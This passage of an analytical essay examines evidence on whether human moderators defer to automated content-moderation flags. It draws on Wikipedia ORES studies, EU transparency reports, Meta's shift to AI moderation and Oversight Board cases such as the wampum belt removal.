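The jumps also don't show how many more edits patrollers revert because RCFilters exists. Patrollers have limited time, and if they spend it on flagged edits, edits just below the threshold may get less attention than they would without flags. Part of the jump would then come from fewer reverts below the threshold rather than more above it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried comparing revert rates before and after the introduction of ORES, but the rates varied too much over time to reveal its effect.

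### A second analysis with much smaller jumps

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same method to 4 million edits from 17 language editions in 2019 and 2020. They also found that flags increased reverts at all three thresholds, which they presented as support for the earlier result, but the size of the effect was very different. The table gives the increase in percentage points. Wang and Zhu's yellow and orange figures are converted from their model's coefficients using the average revert rates in their data.

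| Threshold | TeBlunthuis and colleagues | Wang and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 11.6 | about 0.2 |
| Orange | 22.4 | about 0.7 |
| Red | 7.5 | 3.0 |

One possible reason the estimates differ is that the researchers located the thresholds differently. The thresholds varied between languages and changed over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to work out which threshold applied to each edit, while Wang and Zhu's model has one threshold per filter and language edition. If Wang and Zhu did not allow for changes over time, they would have counted some flagged edits as unflagged and some unflagged edits as flagged, making a real jump look smaller. That would be a reason to trust the larger estimates more.

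Pooling the editions may also obscure differences between them. Wang and Zhu found that a yellow flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.5 in small language editions but had almost no effect in medium and large ones. Red flags had a clear effect in large editions but no detectable effect in small ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that patrollers on large editions focus on removing the worst vandalism quickly, while those on small editions try to check every doubtful edit.

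TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated a single τ for all editions and applied it to English Wikipedia's baseline. Their yellow estimate of 1.23 is almost the same as Wang and Zhu's 1.26 for small editions alone. This could be a coincidence, but it makes the 12-point jump on English Wikipedia, the largest edition, less convincing. Both teams' results support the conclusion that flags lead to more reverts, though how many more is still uncertain.

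### Who made the edit

Patrollers have long been suspicious of people who edit without an account. TeBlunthuis and colleagues wanted to know whether flags reduced this bias by drawing attention to damage from everyone else. They ran separate comparisons for different types of editor, with these average results:

| Threshold and type of editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|
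| Yellow, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow, registered without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow, registered with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Just below the orange threshold, patrollers reverted edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as similarly scored edits by registered editors. The real disparity was probably greater, because ORES overestimates the damage done by unregistered editors, so their edits are less likely to be damaging than registered editors' edits with the same score. An orange flag reduced the gap from 18 points to about 6, even though ORES is biased against unregistered editors.

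At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors, but registered editors made only about 6 percent of the edits there. Wang and Zhu found that the gap between the two groups narrowed only at the yellow threshold. This narrowing appeared in small editions, reversed in medium ones, and was undetectable in large ones.

The yellow figures also conflict with the overall result. The flag raised reverts by an estimated 5.7 points for unregistered editors and 9.7 for registered ones, so the overall effect should lie between those numbers, but it was estimated at 11.6. All three estimates could be right only if the mix of editors changed abruptly at the threshold, and then edits on the two sides would not be comparable. The estimates come from separate models, so it is more likely that at least one is off by a few points.

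A yellow flag raised reverts by 12.5 points for registered editors without a user page and by only 3.4 points for those with one. The opposite might be expected, because people without a user page are probably new and patrollers may already watch them closely. The two groups did not differ detectably at the higher thresholds, where there were few edits by people with user pages (687 near the red threshold).

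TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that patrollers may not have been unduly suspicious of editors without user pages before the flag appeared. The table supports this, since the two groups' revert rates were only 1.6 points apart without the flag. The flag therefore had little bias to correct, but that doesn't explain why it created a gap of nearly 11 points. The researchers also consider bias in ORES and the possibility that flags reinforce some signals about an editor while replacing others. For example, a patroller might excuse a yellow dot beside an established editor's name but think the same dot beside a newcomer's name confirms a suspicion.

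### Were the extra reverts mistakes?

If patrollers followed wrong flags, they probably reverted more good edits. To test this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked how often a third person later undid a revert, which is an imperfect sign that the revert was a mistake.

Among unregistered editors, the share of reverts that someone undid fell from 3.08 percent just below the orange threshold to 2.81 percent just above it, and from 3.33 to 2.92 percent at the red threshold. The orange result is uncertain because the interval for the change in odds excludes zero, but the interval for the change in percentage points runs from a fall of 0.55 to a rise of 0.27. The share did not clearly change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for editors without user pages.

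TeBlunthuis and colleagues take the falls as evidence that flags reduced the false positive rate, which they define as the chance that a good edit gets reverted. But they measured the share of reverts that were mistakes, which can fall while more good edits are reverted. At the orange threshold, their own figures imply that this happened:

| Per 100 edits by unregistered editors | Just below orange | Just above orange |
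|---|---|---|
| Reverts | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Reverts that a third person undid | 1.03 | 1.41 |

Edits just above and just below the threshold should include the same number of good ones. If undone reverts are a fair measure of mistakes, an unregistered editor's good edit was about 37 percent more likely to be reverted just above the threshold than just below it. The flag slightly lowered the share of reverts that were mistakes, but it led to so many more reverts that the number of mistakes rose. At the red threshold, where reverts increased much less, the number of undone reverts per hundred edits would have stayed roughly the same.

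The flags may still benefit the platform overall. The orange flag added almost 17 reverts per hundred edits, and third parties undid only about 0.4 more. Assuming the flag didn't affect how people treated the other reverts, third parties undid 2.3 percent of the additional ones. But many mistaken reverts probably go unnoticed, particularly when the editor is a newcomer who doesn't know how to object. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that well-meaning newcomers make many of the edits near the yellow threshold, and that reverting their work can drive them away.

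### Finding damage or believing the flag

A flag could affect whether a patroller opens an edit or how she judges it, and the edit history would look the same in both cases. Suppose patrollers open 50 of every 100 edits just below the orange threshold and revert 25 of them. Just above it, they revert about 47 of every 100. They could have opened 94 edits and still reverted half, in which case the flag only drew their attention to more edits. Or they could have still opened 50 and reverted 47 of them because the flag made the edits seem worse.

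The distinction matters for platforms that queue flagged posts, because moderators have to open every post in the queue. They will read the remark about the uncle whether or not it has a mark beside it. If the Wikipedia flags only attracted attention, even a 22-point jump would not be evidence that moderators defer to a classifier.

In a summary of their paper, TeBlunthuis and colleagues acknowledge that flagged edits are more visible and appear more likely to be damaging. They think attention explains the results for registered and unregistered editors, because patrollers were already watching unregistered editors and the flags helped them find damage they would otherwise have missed. *CST* (2026), which proposes a tool for moderators of web discussions, similarly says that moderators can use a risk score to see where to look, but not what to read or how to check it.

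Wang and Zhu's comparison of busy and quiet pages supports this explanation. They divided edits into three groups by how many people had edited the same article within about two weeks before or after. Yellow and orange flags raised reverts on the quietest pages but had no detectable effect on the busiest. Somebody would probably have seen an edit on a busy page anyway, so a flag there could increase reverts mainly by changing people's judgment, which the yellow and orange flags apparently didn't do. However, a page's regular editors may also know its subject well enough to disregard a wrong flag. Red flags increased reverts on busy pages too, by about 2.3 points. That increase could come from changed judgment or from the bots.

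The user-page result is harder to explain by attention alone. Before the flag, patrollers reverted edits by people with and without user pages at similar rates, so they don't seem to have watched either group much more closely. The flag had a far larger effect on people without pages. Perhaps patrollers who saw a yellow dot opened more of that group's edits, or opened both groups' edits equally often but judged people without pages more harshly.

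If patrollers had merely obeyed the flags, we would expect them to revert more edits that they would otherwise have read and accepted, and other editors to undo a larger share of those reverts. Instead, the share of reverts undone was low and fell slightly. This doesn't rule out deference, because the flag could also have influenced the editors who might have undone the reverts. Someone who sees an orange dot beside the original edit may assume that the revert was justified, or may not want to defend an edit that the software has marked as damaging. Fewer people would then undo mistaken reverts, so patrollers who deferred to the flags could appear accurate.

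Edits just above and below the threshold are comparable, but the *reverted* edits on each side are not, because the flag affected which edits patrollers reverted. The share of reverts that were later undone could be lower simply because the flag led patrollers to revert more easy cases, even if they judged the difficult ones no better.

Records of which edits each patroller opened, and which colours she had switched on, would help. They wouldn't be enough, because patrollers choose what to open and may open flagged and unflagged edits for different reasons. An experiment could separate the effects:

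- To measure judgment, give patrollers a random set of edits, require them to read every one, and show the dots to only half of the patrollers.
- To measure attention, move randomly chosen edits to the top of the list without indicating that they might be damaging.
- To find out whether flags discourage people from undoing mistakes, ask experienced editors to review reverted edits with the dots and usernames hidden.

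The last test would also catch mistaken reverts that nobody noticed. Until someone runs such experiments, the Wikipedia data show that flags change what happens to an edit, but they don't show that patrollers believe flags they should reject.

### Reddit and later field trials

*Crossmod* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2019) provides some related evidence from Reddit. It describes a system that predicts which comments a moderator would remove, based on past decisions by moderators in many communities. The researchers tested the system in a simulation of live conversations from two communities with over 10 million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed a random sample of the comments it had scored and said they would have removed 95.3 percent of those it flagged, but 98.3 percent of those flagged comments were still online.

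This fits the attention explanation, because the moderators apparently had plenty of unacceptable comments left to find. Moderators may also have seen some of the comments in their original threads and let them stay. The 95.3 percent is an agreement rate, and without a comparison group it can't show whether the moderators deferred. Saying that a comment should be removed is also easier than removing it and answering the author's complaint. According to an Illinois CS talk description, a Reddit community with over 14 million members later adopted Crossmod, but the figures above come from the earlier simulation.

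Later field studies have mostly examined software that acts without a moderator. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) examines how automatic enforcement affects users' behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. In the second trial, one group's newsfeeds left out posts and comments that the classifier scored at 0.70 or higher, while the other group saw everything. Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia comparison, but nobody reviewed the classifier's decisions, so it can't show whether a person would have corrected them.

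Reddit could now run a more relevant experiment. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Rules Hub, a tool that uses AI to judge whether posts and comments violate the intent of a community's rules. Moderators decide whether it removes suspected violations automatically or flags them for review. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release later in 2026. Comparing communities that chose different settings would be misleading, because those with the most abuse might be the most likely to choose automatic removal. Reddit could instead send moderators both suspected violations and ordinary posts, and hide the AI's verdict on a random half of them. This would measure how seeing the verdict affects moderators' decisions about posts they are already reviewing.

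## What platform records and published cases show

Platforms can calculate an override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, without running an experiment. This rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers correct the classifier, because careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same rate.

Suppose p is the classifier's precision, c is the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, and w is the share of correct flags that they wrongly overturn. Then

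override rate = (1 − p)c + pw.

On platform A, 80 percent of flags are correct, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones. On platform B, 60 percent of flags are correct, and reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong ones. Reviewers on both platforms overturn 5 percent of correct flags.

| Per 100 flags | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong flags caught | 12 | 12 |
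| Correct flags overturned | 4 | 3 |
| Override rate | 16% | 15% |
| Wrong flags upheld | 8 | 28 |

A's reviewers catch twice the share of classifier errors that B's do, but the override rates differ by only one point. Eight of A's 84 removals are mistakes, compared with 28 of B's 85.

Rechecking only the overrides would miss the problem and make platform B's reviewers look slightly better, because 12 of their 15 overrides are right, compared with 12 of 16 on platform A. Each platform would also have to give a random sample of upheld flags to experts who can't see the flag or the first decision. Interpreting a change in the override rate over time would require the same kind of sample, because the rate can fall when the classifier improves or when reviewers stop checking.

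### Reversals on appeal

Reversals on appeal are even weaker evidence about reviewers, because only some users appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Users appeal 30 of the mistaken removals and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The platform restores 21 of the 30 harmless posts and, by mistake, 2 of the 45 violations. It has reversed 23 of 75 appealed decisions, or 31 percent, which is about three times the true error rate of 10 percent. The reversals are 2.3 percent of all removals, less than a quarter of the true rate.

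An appeal reviewer who can see the earlier removal may also defer to it. If deference led the platform to restore only 9 of the 30 harmless posts, the reversal rate would fall to 15 percent, and the original decisions would look more accurate even though they had not changed.

The largest published figure happens to be close to the one in the example. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that gives people a right to challenge moderation decisions. The total includes account suspensions and posts that platforms made harder to find. The figure doesn't separate decisions made by software from those made by people, so it can't show whether reviewers had upheld wrong flags.

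Most users probably don't appeal. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports 630 million moderation decisions by eight large social media platforms in the EU in the second half of 2025. That is nearly four times the number of appeals the Commission counted for all platforms over about two years.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who lose a Facebook or Instagram account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. A reversal in such a case would come from another automated system rather than a human moderator.

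Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. The European Commission says these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. People who do this have usually lost once already and still think they are right, so they are even less typical than those who appeal to the platform.

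Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists posts that platforms left up, as well as posts they removed, among the disputes it accepts. Euronews (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 the centre overturned 70 percent of the 1,400 decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left up reported hate speech. Those are possible misses rather than wrong flags. A reviewer might have trusted a classifier's low score for the post, or the platform might have rejected the report without human review.

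### Error rates in the EU reports

Since July 2025, large platforms have had to use a common template for their EU transparency reports, which includes error rates for automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures from the first reports under the new rules, which cover the second half of 2025. Recall is the share of violations that the software found. The last column is calculated from the other three.

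| Platform | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Tested content that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 100% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 99% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 92% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 84% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% | about 96% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% | about 75% |
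| YouTube, without ads | 86.4% | 0.15% | 98.9% | about 1% |

The calculation works as follows. If a share v of the tested content breaks the rules, and r is recall, then misses make up v(1 − r) of the content and wrong flags make up v(r/p − r). Together these are all the errors, or 1 − a, where a is accuracy. So

v = (1 − a) / (1 − 2r + r/p).

The table's entries for Facebook and Instagram are based on the assumption that Meta rounded its accuracy to the nearest whole percent, as it seems to have done with its other figures.

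If each platform calculated its figures from a single sample, violations made up almost all of TikTok's sample and almost none of Facebook's. Software that flagged no posts at all would have been over 99 percent accurate on Facebook's sample and about 4 percent accurate on TikTok's, so comparing the two platforms' accuracy is pointless. Comparing their precision isn't much safer, because precision also depends on how common violations are.

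Snapchat can't have used a single sample for all three figures, because with 94 percent precision and 95 percent recall, accuracy must be at least 89 percent. YouTube's recall is also hard to believe. It would mean that the software found 15 of every 10,000 violations, yet YouTube reported nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative in the same six months. YouTube may have defined recall differently.

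TikTok's figures show how much a definition can matter. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2 percent accuracy and about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. In its report six months later, accuracy was 91.8 percent. The drop more likely reflects a change in what TikTok counted than a sudden collapse in accuracy. Social Media Today (2026) puts TikTok's removals for the first half of 2026 at around 104 million, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

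TikTok's public summary used the more flattering number. According to Social Media Today, the company said that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions had been "confirmed as correct", which matches the precision in the table. If reviewers saw the original decision first, some of these confirmations could reflect deference, just as pre-filled labels inflated the parsers' accuracy in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues.

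Software made 94.1 percent of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. If its precision was still 97.6 percent, it wrongly removed more than two million posts. Those errors did not come from moderators deferring to the software, because none reviewed the posts. Over the same period, TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

These error rates are also weak evidence about the flags that reach a moderator. Platforms tend to automate the decisions in which their classifiers have the highest confidence, so flags in the review queue are probably less precise than automated removals. For the override formula, the reports give a rough value of p for automated removals rather than flags sent for review, and no value for c or w.

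The EU's public database of individual moderation decisions can't show how often moderators override automated flags. A platform has to file a record there when it restricts a post or an account. If a moderator sees a wrong flag and leaves the post alone, there is no restriction to record, so the database contains flags that moderators upheld but not those they overrode.

It is also hard to identify the decisions in which a person checked a machine's output. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't label any of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99 percent of its decisions in the database as partly automated, although its report gives a very high share as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, yet it recorded them on the same day as the posts, which Trujillo and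 colleagues consider implausible. The totals also differ between sources. LinkedIn's report lists about 4 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its own rules, while the database lists about 150,000.

Meta started publishing another measure, global "enforcement precision", with its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). This measure could show whether Meta is making fewer enforcement mistakes overall. To show whether reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes, Meta would have to calculate precision before and after human review of the same flags.

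### Meta's comparison of AI with people

Meta's most prominent recent figures compare AI with reviewers and don't measure how the two work together. The company told the Guardian in November 2026 that its newer AI systems find 10 percent more violations, in addition to the 13 percent reduction in mistakes mentioned earlier. Harrison Dupré quotes the statement, in which Meta attributes both figures to "the latest tests". The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the same figures from a Financial Times report, where Meta attributed them to tests since March.

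Both percentages are relative. A 13 percent reduction could mean that errors fell from 10 percent of decisions to 8.7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.87 percent. Reviewers would have far more mistakes left to catch in the first case.

Meta's employees, by contrast, told the Guardian that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes fixed. Layoffs had cut some teams by as much as two-thirds, according to a passage from the Guardian's report quoted in Heer (2026), *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. An insider quoted by the Financial Times also complained of too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

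Both accounts may be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10 percent of posts in every language, while the AI makes mistakes on 7.5 percent of posts in the languages it handles well and 13.5 percent in the others. If four-fifths of posts are in the languages it handles well, the AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall, but employees who deal with the other languages see more errors than before.

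Outside monitoring adds a little support for the employees' claims. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites the group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase could come from more mistakes, more enforcement of the rules or more people reporting takedowns to the group. Meta denies political bias and points out that users can appeal.

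Meta compares decisions by AI with decisions by people, and its employees mostly describe what goes wrong when too few people are left to check. Neither account measures what happens when a reviewer checks a flag. The human results in Meta's comparison are also ambiguous, because if the reviewers in its tests could see an older classifier's flags, some of their mistakes may have come from following those flags.

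The new systems may also have learned some of their mistakes from human reviewers. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online) reports that Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Reviewers would have trouble catching errors the models learned from decisions like their own.

### The wampum belt

Individual cases can show details that the statistics leave out. The Oversight Board is an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Its *Wampum belt* decision describes a mistaken flag that two people upheld, one after the other. The post in that case resembles the remark about the uncle.

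In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work made of shells. The belt depicted the story of unmarked graves found at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. Its title was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", after a slogan used to justify such schools. The artist explained the images in the post, apologised for any pain they caused survivors and wrote that they were meant only to raise awareness of the story.

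No user reported the post, but Meta's automated systems flagged it the next day as possible hate speech. A content classifier "was not very confident" that it broke the rules, but another classifier predicted that many people would see it. Because hate speech does more harm when it spreads widely, the system sent the post to a reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region, who judged it to be hate speech and removed it the same day. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region reached the same conclusion.

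Meta called the removal an "enforcement error" and restored the post on August 27, but only after the Board had selected the case. The Board later found the post was unambiguously not hate speech. Meta's policy allows people to quote hate speech to condemn it, and the Board thought the quotation marks around the title should have made a reviewer look more closely.

The decision doesn't specify whether either reviewer saw a flag, a score or highlighted words, so the case isn't a clear example of deference. The first reviewer may have seen only the post. Its presence in the queue could itself have suggested a violation, which would have been misleading here because the post was queued largely because of its expected audience. The classifier apparently had lower confidence than the reviewers did. Seeing a low score might have encouraged the first reviewer to override the classifier.

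Meta told the Board that it doesn't tell appeal reviewers that a user has contested an earlier decision, or what that decision was, because it believes this would bias them. If that procedure worked as described, the second reviewer didn't simply copy the first, and both could have made the same mistake independently.

The decision gives several reasons why they might have. Meta told moderators in its internal guidance to lean towards removal when the purpose of quoted hate speech was unclear, and warned that even a clear statement of purpose would not always be enough. The guidance gave them little help in telling hate speech from speech that quotes it to condemn it. The Board also thought that reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region might know less about the history of Indigenous peoples in North America, though Meta said reviewers did not need that knowledge to judge the post correctly.

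Nobody can now tell which explanation is right. Moderators didn't record their reasons for individual decisions, and Meta could not say why the error happened twice. The Board asked about the classifier's performance and thresholds, but Meta said it did not have time to prepare the information. Meta had also never measured how accurately its systems handled artistic expression of this kind. Reviewers marked posts only as violating or not, so Meta had no ready-made sample of posts that quote hate speech for a permitted reason.

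### An experiment that changed two things

The Board asked Meta to test whether appeal reviewers become more accurate when they know that a user has contested the first decision. Reviewers who know this might defer to the colleague who made that decision or read more carefully.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* describes an experiment from June 2018 in which users could make a second appeal and explain themselves in a text box. Reviewers knew someone had already reviewed the post. Meta says only 2 percent of the information users supplied supported overturning the original decision, and many comments contained only fragments or expressions of anger.

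The experiment doesn't answer the Board's question because it introduced the user's comments and the knowledge of an earlier review at the same time. The 2 percent describes how useful the comments were, not how accurately reviewers judged the posts. To measure the effect of knowing about the earlier decision, Meta would have to give the same posts to two groups of reviewers, tell only one group about that decision, and compare both groups' answers with an expert's.

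In December 2020, Meta tried letting users choose from a menu of reasons for their appeal, including that Facebook had misunderstood the post's context or intent. Meta reports that this extra context could affect the outcome, but gives no accuracy rates. Such a menu might have helped the artist, because a reviewer who reads that the user meant to condemn an insult can check that specific claim against the post.

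### Mistakes that spread

Reviewers' mistakes can also spread through automated systems. In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* case (2022), Meta had wrongly added a harmless cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software then removed every copy it recognised. Users filed 215 appeals and won 98 percent of them, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

That reversal rate shows that appeals worked well for the users who filed them, but each successful appeal restored only one copy of the cartoon and didn't stop the next removal. The Board doesn't say how many other users lost the image and never appealed. It warned that banks of this kind can amplify a wrong decision by a single reviewer.

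A classifier can spread moderators' mistakes by learning from them. In a case about a post on the isolation of Abdullah Öcalan, a jailed Kurdish leader, Meta had misplaced guidance from 2017 that its moderators should have followed. The Oversight Board asked Meta to remove the resulting wrong decisions from its classifiers' training data where necessary. Otherwise, a classifier could flag a new post because of the old mistake, and a moderator working without the guidance would have no reason to reject the flag.

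Software can also prevent a correction by ranking a post too low for anyone to review. In another case, a news outlet appealed against the removal of a post, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer upheld the decision. Meta then put the post in a queue for finding and reversing wrongful removals. According to the Oversight Board, nobody reviewed it there because Meta had too few Urdu-speaking reviewers assigned and its automated systems gave the post a lower priority score than others. Meta reconsidered the removal only after the Board selected the case.

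Adding more reviewers does not guarantee that mistakes are corrected either. Gizmodo reports on three cases in which moderators had treated posts about abortion as threats. Second reviews upheld two of the removals. In the third case, a reviewer disagreed, but another then sided with the original decision. Six of the seven people involved had found a violation, and the Board later overturned the decisions.

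### What selected cases can prove

The wampum belt case shows that a reviewer can uphold a wrong flag, and that a second reviewer can do the same without knowing about the first decision. It doesn't show how often this happens. If a reviewer had correctly rejected the flag, the post would have stayed up and the artist would have had nothing to appeal to the Board, so a collection of wrongful removals contains almost no successful overrides.

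Two reviewers can also both miss a wrong flag without being careless or deferential. If the two independent reviewers in the earlier example each catch 80 percent of wrong flags, and every affected user appeals, both would still miss 40,000 of every million wrong flags. Those cases could fill the Board's docket for years.

Published cases are more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring deference. The wampum belt decision suggests comparing reviewers from different regions and recording what each of them saw. Giving reviewers a few hundred similar test posts, half of them without a flag, would reveal more about deference than studying another few hundred appeals.

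### Human review of language-model decisions

Meta's move to language models has led the Oversight Board to ask what human reviewers should do in the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1, the Board announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. It sees possible benefits from language models, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. It also warns that these models can be biased, invent facts and misread sarcasm, humour and coded language.

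The Board has not yet said which decisions a person should review, or what that person should see. It asked the public for views on how platforms should route content and escalate cases to people, and on how to test and audit the models. It had already called for independent oversight of the transition and for data that would let outsiders judge how well the systems perform.

The kind of mistake the Board describes makes it hard to decide which posts people should review. If they review only the posts a model labels with low confidence, they will never see a joke that the model labels a threat with high confidence. Blind review of a random sample of high-confidence decisions would catch some of those errors.

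The Board says it has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. It could use that access to find out what the reviewer's screen showed when the wampum belt post arrived, which it had been unable to establish.
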